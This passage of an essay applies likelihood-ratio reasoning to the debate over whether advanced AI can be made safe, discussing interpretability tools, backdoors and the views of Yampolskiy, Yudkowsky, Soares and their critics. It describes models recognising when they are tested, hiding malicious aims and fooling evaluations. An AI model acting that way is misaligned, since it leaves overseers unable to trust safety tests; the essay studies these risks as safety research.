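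An optimist can say that the first result is what we would expect if people can teach an AI system values and not just answers. A pessimist can say that the models were weak, the test was fictional, and a system that had only learned what its trainers like to see would also have improved. The pessimist can also point to the last result, in which a better score did not mean a safer model. Optimists should take that result seriously because it is direct evidence that developers can fool themselves with their own tests. But the separate audits exposed the problem, so the tests did not all share the same flaw.

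In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Someone who trusts in steady improvement can answer that the team found the weakness while the systems were still correctable. That is true and gives a reason to expect repairs later, but the remark still counts against the idea that today's methods are nearly good enough.

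Suppose a reader thinks that a result like the one about ethical advice had a 60% chance of appearing by now if people can make advanced AI safe, and a 40% chance if they cannot. The result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety. The same reader gives a remark like Lindsey's a 50% chance if people can make advanced AI safe and a 75% chance if they cannot, for a ratio of 2/3. Together, the result and the remark leave the reader's odds unchanged. A reader who started at 1% would move to 1.5% by counting only the result, or to 0.7% by counting only the remark. So even a reader who counts only the evidence for one side should not have moved far in 2026.

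OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model knew when people were testing it, which makes it more likely that all such tests share a flaw. The natural response is to look for evidence that does not depend on behaviour. In an interview with Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans discusses tools that read a model's internal activity. These could in principle reveal a plan to deceive in a model that acts innocently, and a model may find them hard to evade because its training gives it no feedback on what they detect. Results so far are mixed. One kind of tool, the activation oracle, can recover information that a model is hiding, but it also produces made-up explanations. Evans is less hopeful about finding a backdoor, a planted behaviour activated by a secret trigger, before it has been triggered.

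Such a tool could raise the ceiling in the table. Suppose it flags 80% of systems with hidden aims and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Combined with twenty passes and a 10% chance that an unsafe system recognises every test, it would raise the observer's probability from 1% to about 20%, provided that a system able to fool the tests could not also fool the tool. Researchers can estimate the two error rates by hiding aims in some models and asking a second team to identify them. The rates might be worse for aims that arise by accident, but both sides could still state beforehand how much a given score would change their estimates.

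### How each position does

Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate fails the test. His argument supports the claim that nobody can guarantee safety, but the estimate requires much more than that. He has also said in advance that success with the next few models would not settle the matter. The closest he comes to naming something that would lower his estimate is a mechanism for controlling superintelligence that scales. He told The Great Simplification that he knew of no paper or patent that even claims to have one. But if the mechanism must work forever without a single failure, no experiment could show that it does, so he would need to say what lesser performance would persuade him to lower his estimate.

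Yampolskiy's past conduct is more encouraging. He worked on the problem for almost a decade before arguments about the individual tools convinced him that control was impossible, so arguments could presumably change his mind back. Someone who gives control a 0.1% chance of being possible would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. Three lines of evidence with a ratio of 10 each could together provide that, if one clever system could not defeat all three. Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence could, which makes his prior near-dogmatic for as long as he holds that view.

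Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to methods like today's, so a mature science of how training produces an AI's aims would be a reason to lower their estimate. This condition is genuine but vague. Barnett and colleagues complain that the two never make clear predictions in advance, and neither S.K. nor the book's defenders on the forum respond by naming an experiment whose success would make Yudkowsky and Soares less worried. The near-certainty in the book's title also fails the test of reliability, because it leaves too little room for a mistake in a long informal argument.

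Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintaining that their theory had always allowed for it. Friendly chatbots were surely somewhat more probable if alignment is easy than if it is hopeless, so the two should have become at least slightly less confident that it is hopeless. But the change might be hard to see. A likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety lowers that confidence only from 99% to about 98%, which would look like stubbornness to anyone hoping for 50%. Judging the two fairly would require their odds from before and after, and they have mostly expressed their view in words.

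Soares's estimate for the next decade passes the test if "more than 50%" means a figure not far above 50%. So does his MIRI colleague's estimate of 75%, which a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it would bring to even odds. Soares's belief led him to stop saving for retirement about ten years ago, which shows that he is sincere but not whether he would start again if the evidence changed. He said the Hugging Face incident gave him hope because it showed the public parts of his argument without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm. That hope was about how people would respond to the danger, and a change in their response is one of the two things that could lower his estimate.

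The critics should take the same tests. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence that AI systems hide malicious motives, so they have in effect named something that would worry them. But if systems able to hide such motives could also avoid discovery, the critics might never see that evidence. They could add an earlier warning sign, such as a dangerous behavior that kept returning in new models however often developers trained it away.

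Near-certainty that AI cannot be made safe also matters less to the decision whether to allow superintelligence than people who hold that view may think. Suppose a government would allow superintelligence only if it were 99% sure of its safety. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach that threshold. Someone at 50% would need a ratio of 99, and Yampolskiy, at 99.9%, would need nearly 99,000. All three would refuse permission today. They would disagree much more about funding research on making AI safe, which looks like a good investment to someone who gives safety a 50% chance but a waste of money to someone who gives it 0.1%. People who are wrongly certain that such research cannot work may therefore help prevent research that could have shown them their mistake.
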